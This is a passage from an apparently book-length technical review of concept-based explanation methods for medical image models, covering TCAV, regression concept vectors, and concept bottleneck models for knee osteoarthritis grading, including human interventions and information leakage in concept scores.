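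For cabs, all four networks still did well without captions, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the caption every time. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable.

The researchers also tested whether people could get the same information from heat maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed each person maps from one of two networks, one with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. The maps were made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For each class and type of map, participants looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales and their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

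People who saw the heat maps identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, the picture mattered more, but people who saw maps from the network with reliable captions thought the caption did. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other did not.

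This is good evidence that people misread heat maps, but the comparison favours TCAV in two ways. Nobody tested whether people understood TCAV scores, and TCAV had to distinguish between only two concepts, both planted by the researchers. The ground truth is also only approximate. High accuracy without a caption shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one.

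A similar experiment gave a worse result. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs with matching captions. No dog carried the caption "cat", so that caption should lower the "dog" score. Yet when they computed sensitivities as TCAV does, on pictures with every combination of animal and caption, the caption "cat" appeared to raise the "dog" score on every picture. A more flexible concept classifier produced similar results, so the linear classifier was not the only problem. They attribute the error to the gradient, which can indicate the wrong direction of effect for a large change such as swapping a caption.

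### Grading disease in the retina

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes. Doctors grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) on photographs of the back of the eye, using findings such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the findings that doctors look for at that grade and a low score to an irrelevant one.

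For grade 1, the mildest disease, microaneurysms scored high, as expected. The concept the paper calls aneurysms also scored fairly high, although doctors associate it with grade 2. This seemed consistent with the model's errors, since it often graded mild cases as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

This explanation is incomplete because the TCAV score for grade 1 measures only whether a concept raises the grade 1 score. To push a mild case up to grade 2, aneurysms would have to raise the grade 2 score by more. TCAV gave the doctor a reasonable suspicion, which someone could test by changing the aneurysms in an image and comparing the changes in both scores.

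Storås and Sundgaard (2024) examined the disease again with public data in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. They trained DenseNet-121 on about 42,000 graded photographs from four collections and tested six findings. For each finding, they used 45 images with it and 45 without it, and repeated the test with 20 different sets of images without it. They balanced the other findings between the two sets so that a vector for haemorrhages, for example, would be less likely to pick up the microaneurysms that often accompany them.

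Most of the results followed the grading rules. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1, and the growth of new blood vessels ranked highest for grade 4, the only grade in which it occurs. The exception was grade 2, where the top concept was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several grade 2 photographs did show such vessels. They think the concept's high score for grade 2 may partly explain why the model graded several grade 3 eyes as grade 2.

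The explanation agrees with the grading rules, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. Storås and Sundgaard also cropped the concept images to the area around the finding, and the scores hardly changed. The vectors may already have captured the small findings, but the crops had to be at least 520 pixels wide, so some removed almost nothing and the check was inconclusive.

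The study also shows why researchers choose TCAV over a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the findings and then uses them to predict the grade. Only one collection, with 1,842 photographs, had labels for both the grade and all six findings. A bottleneck model trained on it graded 24.8 percent of the combined test photographs correctly, compared with 81.2 percent for the ordinary network. A version that used four findings, for which there was more data, reached 71.9 percent.

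On test photographs from the one fully labelled collection, the difference was smaller, at 55.0 percent against 66.7 percent. The six-finding bottleneck model was slightly ahead when every grade counted equally (56.0 against 55.2 percent). TCAV needs only a few dozen examples per concept and does not change the better-trained network. But, unlike a bottleneck model, it does not let doctors correct a finding and see a new grade.

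### Concepts that come in degrees

Many clinical concepts, such as heart enlargement and joint space narrowing, vary by degree, so sorting images into those with and without the concept discards information. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaced TCAV's linear classifier with a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as the average area of cell nuclei. The regression's weights form a vector that points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest.

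They also wanted to correct a weakness of the TCAV score, which counts positive sensitivities regardless of their size. Suppose one concept has a sensitivity of 0.001 on all ten images of a class, and another has a sensitivity of 2 on six images and −0.1 on four. The first concept gets a TCAV score of 1.0 and the second gets 0.6, although the second has far more influence on average.

Graziani and colleagues proposed a different score:

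Br = R² × (mean sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² measures how well the regression fits, with 1 for a perfect fit, and the standard deviation measures how much the sensitivities vary between images. Dividing by the largest value among the concepts makes Br run from −1 to 1. On patches of breast tissue, the texture measure contrast pushed the network towards "tumour" (TCAV 0.75, Br 0.25), and another, correlation, pushed it strongly the other way (TCAV 0.1, Br −1). A measure of nuclear shape that the regression could barely fit got a Br close to 0, but the TCAV test did not clearly rule it out.

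Br is higher when the fit is good and the sensitivities are consistent, but it only partly accounts for their size. If every sensitivity for a concept were ten times larger, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold and Br would stay the same.

### Concept vectors on radiographs

Soon afterwards, according to Salahuddin and colleagues, Yeche and others used regression vectors on mammograms to find which measurements of shape and texture mattered when a network classified calcifications and masses. Yeche's team also introduced another score to overcome the shortcomings of both Br and TCAV. In pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* still gives TCAV as its example of a method for probing an existing model.

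 That 2026 review sums up the bargain: somebody has to collect labelled examples of each concept, but clinicians can then check the explanation directly.

To study how concepts combine, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a network to grade knee osteoarthritis on 16,249 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. For each concept, they copied the network's later layers and retrained the copy to detect that concept from the same activations. They then fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the concepts, to predict the network's grade.

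A tree can represent combinations that a single score per concept cannot, such as a high grade only when two findings occur together. In the knee tree, the presence of a finding usually led to a higher grade, as Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili expected from how experts grade. This makes the tree plausible, but its faithfulness depends on how often the tree and the concept detectors together reproduce the network's grades.

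In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used concept vectors to alter chest X-rays. They worked with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. Adding the vector for an enlarged heart to those numbers produced an X-ray with a larger heart, and subtracting it produced a smaller one. They then compared the changed area with boxes drawn by radiologists. For enlarged hearts, the overlap reached 0.363 with the best vector, against 0.286 for an existing method. For atelectasis it was 0.039, against 0.096 for the existing method, and for small nodules it was close to zero. The autoencoder rebuilt small details poorly, and nodules can appear anywhere in the lungs, whereas the heart stays in one place.

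Their vectors also varied widely. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two atelectasis vectors made from different batches of the NIH collection had an average similarity of 0.27. When one came from NIH and the other from CheXpert, the average was 0.10, an angle of about 84 degrees. Averaging many vectors from each collection before comparing them raised the similarity to 0.41. Maksudov and colleagues point out that random vectors had a similarity of about 0, so the vectors from the two collections do have something in common. But two hospitals that each built a single "atelectasis" vector this way would be testing for largely different things.

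### When a vector stands for something else

A concept vector requires a flat, or linear, boundary between the concept images and the rest. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested this on their network for classifying captioned images of cats and dogs. In an early layer, a linear classifier missed the relation between the caption "cat" and the class "dog", but a more flexible classifier detected it. A failed linear test therefore doesn't show that the network ignores a concept. A flexible classifier, however, may itself learn to work out a concept that the original network never computed.

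Concepts that occur together cause a different problem. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created pictures of simple coloured shapes to control which concepts occurred together. In one version, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. The network had to recognise striped triangles, regardless of colour.

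In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high as well. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it probably did not use red. The vector for "red" contained part of the direction for "triangle". The same error could occur with knee X-rays, because bone spurs and a narrowed joint space often appear together. A high score for spurs might come from the narrowing.

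TCAV results can also depend on the choice of layer. For one shape in these pictures, a cross, the TCAV score was positive in one layer and negative in the next, although the vectors in every layer recognised shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, but Nicolson and colleagues found substantial disagreement in 23 percent of the concept-class pairs they tested on the shapes, and in 14 percent on everyday photographs. They recommend testing several layers, which at least reveals such conflicts.

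Nicolson and colleagues' most relevant example for medicine is a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. With random images as the comparison set, the vectors for medical concepts identified their own concept with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But the vector for regular blood vessels was then most similar to the vector for irregular blood vessels, probably because both used the same comparison images and so partly encoded the difference between having visible vessels and having none.

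Irregular features still had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, even with the vectors that barely beat guessing. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores, though a reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them. The vectors for cues unrelated to the disease were more accurate, at 80 to 90 percent, but the results for a ruler in the photograph still changed direction between layers.

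### Which examples, which concepts and how many

Choosing examples is also a problem outside medicine. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and bathrooms. They made two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two collections of labelled photographs. Most of the vectors recognised their concept well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Recognising a concept well therefore does not determine a vector's direction, because a network with hundreds of activations offers many ways to separate the same images.

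Network Dissection's labels also depended on the collection of concept images. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with each of two collections, and 60 units got very different names. One was labelled a "pool table" detector with one collection and a "horse" detector with the other. The researchers advise choosing concept images that resemble the model's training data. For a chest X-ray model, this would mean images from the same hospitals and the same kinds of scanner, which makes public collections less useful than they seem.

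They also questioned whether the concepts are simpler than the classes they explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub, those objects should be at least as easy to learn as the bathroom. The researchers trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept was. Average precision is high when a classifier finds most examples of a concept with few false alarms. The typical concept scored 7.6 percent, and the typical scene 37.5 percent. All five main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom", including the toilet and the bathtub, were harder to learn than "bathroom".

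This casts doubt on explanations in which the network supposedly works out the class from the concepts. It doesn't rule them out, because a network may detect a rough version of a concept that is good enough for its task but misses examples in another collection. Medical findings can also be hard to learn because some cover only a few pixels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can use. They asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then predict which of four classes the model would choose. With a list of 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7 percent of those present and typically spent 17 seconds on an image. With 32 concepts, they recognised 56.8 percent and typically spent 46 seconds. Their predictions were right about 64 percent of the time regardless of the list's length, only slightly better than the 60 percent accuracy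 of people who had seen only example images from each class. Given a choice between shorter lists and more accurate ones, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent preferred 64.

Radiologists would recognise findings on X-rays more reliably than these non-doctors recognised concepts in photographs. But they would still need time to check each finding, and an explanation with hundreds of concepts would take longer to check than the X-ray takes to read.

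## A knee X-ray model that must name its findings first

Researchers use concept vectors to look for a concept inside a network that nobody trained to represent it. A concept bottleneck model needs no such search because its designers choose the concepts before training. The model scores an X-ray on each of a short list of concepts, then computes the severity grade from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named this design and tested it on knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

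### Earlier models with a named middle step

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used named attributes to recognise kinds of animal that were missing from the training pictures. They took 85 attributes from a table that records how strongly people associate each one with each animal. For example, a program that has learned to detect stripes and hooves on other animals can use the table to identify a zebra. According to Koh and colleagues, networks that went straight from image to label soon outperformed these early models, so many researchers came to believe that using concepts reduces accuracy.

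A system for eye scans showed no such loss of accuracy. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) used three-dimensional retinal scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. They trained a first network on 877 partly hand-marked scans to assign each point to one of 15 classes, covering anatomy, disease and image faults. A second network received only the resulting map and recommended how urgently to refer the patient. On 997 test patients, the system's error rate was 5.5 percent, the same as for a network that made recommendations directly from the scans. The best two of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7 and 6.8 percent when given only the scan.

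The tissue map also made it easier to switch to another manufacturer's scanner. The team had to retrain only the first network, because the second uses the map rather than the raw scan. But a map of the whole retina still contains much more detail than the middle step in the knee model, which consists of ten numbers.

### From X-ray to findings to grade

Koh and colleagues write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

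Here x is the X-ray, g is the network that predicts the concepts, f is a smaller network that predicts the grade from those concepts, and ŷ is the predicted grade. The X-ray has 512 by 512 pixels, g(x) is a list of ten numbers, and ŷ is a single number. Since f never receives the X-ray, the image can affect the grade only through the ten numbers.

Developers can give almost any image network this form. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit's output towards the label for its concept. In the knee model, g was ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and f was a three-layer network. The model needs concept labels only for training, because it predicts the concepts itself when given a new X-ray.

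Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In the knee model both losses are squared errors. L_grade compares the predicted grade with the true grade y, and L_concept compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, c, and adds up the errors. Koh and colleagues tried three training schemes:

- **Independent:** g minimises L_concept(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_grade(f(c), y). During training f receives the radiologists' concept values, but in use it receives g's predictions.
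- **Sequential:** g learns as before. Then f learns from g's predictions by minimising L_grade(f(g(x)), y), so it can adapt to g's usual errors.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising L_grade(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_concept(g(x), c).

Training a joint model minimises its squared grade error plus its concept errors multiplied by λ (lambda), a weight the developers choose. Suppose one version of the model has a squared grade error of 0.16 and concept errors that add up to 3, while another has 0.20 and 2. With λ = 1 the totals are 3.16 and 2.20, so training favours the second version, which has the more accurate concepts. With λ = 0.01 they are 0.19 and 0.22, so training favours the first. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose ten middle numbers need not match any finding. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training. For the knees, Koh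 and colleagues used λ = 1, which gave the most accurate grades among the settings that kept the concepts accurate.

### Knees with ten labelled findings

The Kellgren-Lawrence scale, the usual scale for knee osteoarthritis, runs from 0 to 4 and depends mainly on bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space, and sclerosis, which is hardened bone that looks whiter on an X-ray. *U2-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret medical images, summarises the grades. Grade 1 means doubtful narrowing and possibly tiny spurs, grade 2 means definite spurs, and grade 3 means definite narrowing and some sclerosis. Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and deformed bone. Grading is subjective, and *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) notes that readers disagree considerably with one another and with their own earlier readings.

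This scale suits a bottleneck well because the findings define the grade, whereas a diagnosis of pneumonia also depends on symptoms.

The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also scores individual findings. *Application Of Vision-Language Models For Assessing Osteoarthritis Disease Severity* (2024) describes these scores, which follow a published atlas. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 records from 4,172 people, each covering one knee at one of five yearly visits. They assigned each person to only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the 11,320 test records came from people not included in training.

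The researchers dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95 percent of the training X-rays. The remaining ten were four scores for spurs and four for sclerosis, covering the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone, and two for narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint.

Except for narrowing, radiologists scored the findings only in people who had at least grade 2 in one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier study and entered zeros for everyone else, so the concept labels could not separate most grade 0 (healthy) knees from grade 1 (doubtful) knees. They therefore merged these two grades and renumbered the rest, which gave a scale from 0 to 3.

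### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

These are the root mean square errors on the test X-rays:

| Model | Error in the grade | Error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probes) |

The bottleneck did not make the grades less accurate, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. This improvement may be due more to the extra labels than to the bottleneck. When Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to also predict the concepts, without making the grade depend on them, its error fell to 0.425.

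Koh and colleagues also tried bottlenecks on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as the concepts. Unlike on the knee X-rays, the bottlenecks did worse than the ordinary network. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5 percent of the test birds, the joint bottleneck 19.9 percent and the other two about 24 percent. The knee task suited a bottleneck, and the knee model had plenty of labels, unlike Storås and Sundgaard's bottleneck for diabetic retinopathy.

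A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays graded knees about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. But it needed more labels, because each X-ray needs ten concept scores as well as a grade. A quarter of the X-rays therefore requires 2.75 times as many labels as the full set with grades alone. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor already looking at an image can add these scores with little extra effort, whereas a new image may require an invasive procedure on another patient.

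They offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all relations are linear. The image consists of d numbers and there are k concepts. Random noise affects the concepts with variance σ_C² and the grade with variance σ_Y². Excess error is the squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

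((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 image numbers and four times as much noise in the grade as in the concepts, the ratio is (0.01 × 4 + 1) / (4 + 1), or about 0.21, so the bottleneck would have about a fifth of the excess error. If the concepts are much noisier than the grade, the ratio approaches 1 and the advantage disappears. Real X-rays and deep networks do not meet these assumptions, so the formula is only a rough guide to when a bottleneck might help.

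### Reading the concepts from an ordinary network

The 0.680 error in the table comes from linear probes, which are similar to concept vectors. For each concept, Koh and colleagues trained a linear model to predict its value from the ordinary network's activations, and reported results for the layer that worked best. They had rescaled every concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The squared error is therefore roughly the share of variation in the concepts left unexplained, which was about 46 percent for the probes and 28 percent for the bottleneck models. Probes on a network designed to learn interpretable features without concept labels had about the same error as those on the ordinary network (0.676).

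This result is a good reason to train with concepts from the start if developers know which ones doctors use, but it is weaker evidence about what the ordinary network had learned. The concept labels helped shape the bottleneck's g, whereas the probes used activations from a network trained only to predict the grade. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network does represent, as happened with the captioned cats and dogs.

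An accurate probe can show that the activations contain information about joint space narrowing, but it offers no clear way to change the narrowing alone and see whether the grade changes. In a bottleneck model, narrowing on each side of the joint is a single number that a user can overwrite. Koh and colleagues set this limitation of probes aside for their comparison.

### Correcting a finding

Overwriting a predicted concept with the correct value and recomputing the grade is called an intervention. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose f uses only three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3:

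grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.3 × spurs + 0.2 × sclerosis

For one knee, g predicts 2.6 for narrowing, 1.5 for spurs and 1.0 for sclerosis, so the grade is 1.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.95. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and corrects the narrowing score to 1, which changes the grade to 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.15. If the true grade is 1, this one correction reduces the error from 0.95 to 0.15. The real f isn't a simple weighted sum, so the effect of a correction also depends on the other nine values.

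Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the test X-rays, correcting concepts in the same order for every knee and starting with the one whose correction had helped most on the validation set. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because its f had learned from true concept values, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate model when all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly less accurate than the other two when none were.

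In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the grade predictions slightly less accurate, because the predicted values matched the true concepts less closely and f had adapted to them. Such values can also carry extra information about the grade, known as leakage, which a correction removes. The right λ depends on the task. For the birds, where the losses are different, Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 and still got accurate concepts.

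Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced f, a three-layer network, with a single linear layer, although both versions were about equally accurate before correction. They could not explain the difference. Developers therefore have to test corrections directly, because accurate predictions of grades and concepts do not guarantee that corrections will work.

### When a correct value makes the grade worse

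Correcting a single score can make the grade less accurate even if f is sound, because errors sometimes cancel. Take a grade 2 knee whose true scores are 1 for narrowing, 3 for spurs and 3 for sclerosis. The formula above gives 2.0. Suppose g instead predicts 2, 2 and 3, for a grade of 2.2. Correcting only the narrowing score lowers the grade to 1.7, so the error rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Correcting the spurs score as well brings the grade to 2.0.

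*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found pronounced dips in the accuracy of jointly trained models partway through a series of corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied the problem in models that identify bird species and have a side channel, an extra path from the image to the prediction that bypasses the named concepts. Developers add a side channel when the concept list leaves out something important. Partial corrections did more harm when the list explained less about the species.

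One version was trained to predict well once every concept was correct. When the researchers corrected its concepts in random orders, 91.2 percent of the orders still included a point where the predictions were worse than with no correction. That count includes tiny increases in the loss, and the worst increase averaged only 0.0054. Adding a penalty for harmful steps cut the share to 51.4 percent and the average worst increase to 0.0004.

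A model that ignores corrections does no harm, so less harm does not necessarily mean better corrections. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training models for breast ultrasound. When both started from the same uncorrected predictions, the method that produced less harm also lost more of the benefit of the corrections, and its corrected predictions were worse in all 21 comparisons.

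A side channel also causes problems with unusual images. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that a plain bottleneck with every concept corrected was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced everything f received. Models with a side channel did not recover fully, because the noise still reached the prediction through it.

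### Stored labels instead of doctors

In the knee experiment, the corrections came from labels stored in the dataset, and no doctor looked at the model's scores or decided what to change. The simulation therefore assumes that somebody examines the chosen concepts on every X-ray and always enters the stored value. Most of these values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They say careful studies with people would be needed to show this.

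The zeros in the data are another reason for caution. For people who never reached grade 2, a stored zero for bone spurs reflects their grades, not a radiologist's reading of that finding. Entering that zero as a correction may have given the model a hint about the answer. Koh and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed to the improvement.

When doctors made the corrections themselves, the benefit was hard to detect. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images using a bottleneck model. Seven of them changed concept scores, making 93 changes in total. Their diagnoses were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who changed nothing. The changes generally left the concepts at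 least as accurate as before but mostly did not improve the model's own diagnoses. A study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger studies with 705 people recruited online. In one, participants distinguished two species of sparrow with the help of a model that used six visible features. Those who could edit the features changed 33 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. They identified 88 percent of the birds correctly when they had made a change and 79 percent when they had not, though they chose when to make changes. In the other study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as time pressure, and changing the concepts did not improve accuracy. In both studies, about a third of the people who could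 edit the concepts never did. Koh's simulation is therefore an optimistic guide to what people would achieve, because it corrects every wrong score in the concepts it checks.

### A correction changes the model, not the patient

Replacing a narrowing score of 2.6 with 1 changes only the model's estimate of the knee. The new grade shows how f uses narrowing, but not what caused the arthritis or what would happen if a treatment widened the joint space.

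Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling. If swelling is common in severe arthritis but does not cause it, a model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can make the prediction more accurate. But inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis, and reducing swelling in an arthritic knee would not cure it.

The same limit applies when researchers remove a concept. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that grades knees from joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis. Without the joint space evidence, the system's detection rate fell from 88 percent to zero for grade 4 knees and from 76 to 19 percent for grade 3 knees. This is strong evidence that the system relies on joint space narrowing, but it does not show why the joint narrowed.

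A corrected list may not describe a possible patient. Spurs and narrowing tend to worsen together in real knees, but an intervention changes one score and leaves the others as they were. If a user sets narrowing to zero to see how the prediction would change, f may receive a combination that was rare in training, and its output may be unreliable.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model against shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grass, and a network that had learned to recognise them by the sky would fail.

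The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the test birds. The bottleneck models did better but still misidentified between 48.2 and 49.6 percent, probably because many species share each attribute. Black wings appear in front of many kinds of background, so the background is a poor clue to wing colour even when it is a perfect clue to the species.

Koh and colleagues warn against generalising from this test. They do not expect just any set of concepts to make a model more robust, because robustness depends on which concepts the designers choose and on what changes between training and use. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports this warning with tests on models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. The models relied on image backgrounds, which were included in their concept lists. Retraining a linear bottleneck with only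 bird-related concepts improved its results by about 0.13 on the groups where it had done worst.

Leaving backgrounds out of the concept list may not stop a knee X-ray model from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. If a hospital's marker predicts the grade, it will usually predict bone spurs and joint space narrowing too, so the model could learn to predict those concepts from the marker.

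## What the knee model's concept scores really carry

A concept score can unintentionally carry information about the grade as well as a hospital's marker. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for grade information in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using the same 36,369 knee X-rays and ten findings as Koh and colleagues.

### A bottleneck one finding wide

Margeloiu and colleagues trained bottleneck models with room for only one finding, for example bone spurs on the inner side of the shin bone. One finding leaves much of the grade undecided, so these models ought to predict it poorly. To see how poorly, the researchers also predicted the grade from the radiologist's stored value for the same finding. They repeated this for each of the ten findings and averaged the results over five training runs. These are the root mean square errors in the grade:

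| Model | One finding (lowest to highest) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A score that contained only the finding should predict the grade about as well as the finding's true value does. The jointly trained models did much better than that for every finding. Their best error, 0.44, matches that of Koh's ordinary network, which has no bottleneck. The grade is a single number, so a single slot in the bottleneck can hold it, even if that slot is named for a finding.

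Joint training encourages this because the network can shift a score slightly away from the true finding, with little added concept loss, if doing so makes the grade much more accurate. The result is leakage, meaning that the predicted concept contains information about the label that the true concept does not.

### How 0.6 and 0.9 can encode severity

Suppose, for example, that g outputs the probability that a knee has a bone spur, and that two knees both have one, the first at grade 2 and the second at grade 4. The true concept is "yes" for both, so a predictor that has only the true concept can do no better than grade 3 for each, which is off by one grade both times. If g gives the first knee 0.6 and the second 0.9, a doctor who counts anything above 0.5 as a spur sees the same finding twice. But f can learn to map 0.6 to grade 2 and 0.9 to grade 4, and so grade both knees correctly.

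This kind of leakage can make the grade wrong when a doctor corrects a concept score. Suppose f is a straight line through those two points. If a doctor confirms the first knee's spur by setting its score to 1, which is the correct value, the grade rises from 2, which was also correct, to about 4.7.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, express the definition as a quantity:

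I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted ones. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the vertical bar means "given". In the example, if we know only that the spur is present, the grade is equally likely to be 2 or 4, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the score as well removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Nobody knows these uncertainties for real data, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them. They train two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the predicted concepts, and measure how much better the second does. They tried this on artificial data with the leakage set to 30 different levels. The estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, and they were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. A few were negative, which an amount of information cannot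 be, so small estimates need caution. Makonnen and colleagues left real datasets to later work, and the one-finding test remains the more direct evidence for knees.

### Leakage without joint training

Sequential training doesn't use the grades to train g, so it gives g no incentive to encode them. Yet the sequential models had lower errors than the true value for nine of the ten findings and tied on the other. For one finding, the error was 0.61 with the sequential model and 0.70 with the true value. This gap is too regular to ignore, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe the two as similar and blame joint training for the leakage. Even the independent models, whose f learned from true values, had lower errors than those values for six findings.

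A likely reason is that a radiologist's score has only a few steps, while the model can predict any value between them. The model might give 1.6 to a spur that barely counts as a 2, and 2.3 to a large spur that is also labelled 2. Its predictions keep differences in severity that the labels round away. This counts as leakage under the definition, although 1.6 may well describe the first spur better than 2 does.

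Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested concepts whose true values could not help with the task. They used pictures of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture. They trained one network to predict the two concepts, then a second to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. If those probabilities had carried only the concepts' true values, the second network would have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

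They attribute this to the fact that a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two digits that are both clearly not fours can therefore get different values, such as 0.01 and 0.03. An image's two concept probabilities together show roughly where it lies among the other images, and a flexible f can use that information.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used artificial data with three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 percent accuracy. The predicted concepts, which were right only 87 percent of the time, reached 95.9 percent. When the researchers squeezed the concept outputs into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped to 89.5 percent, although squeezing the outputs does not change how the concepts relate to the label. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts explain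 its predictions.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the three concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". If only one of those two numbers is positive, the answer depends on the third. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow an AUROC of only 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a score that contained only its own concept.

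### With all ten true findings

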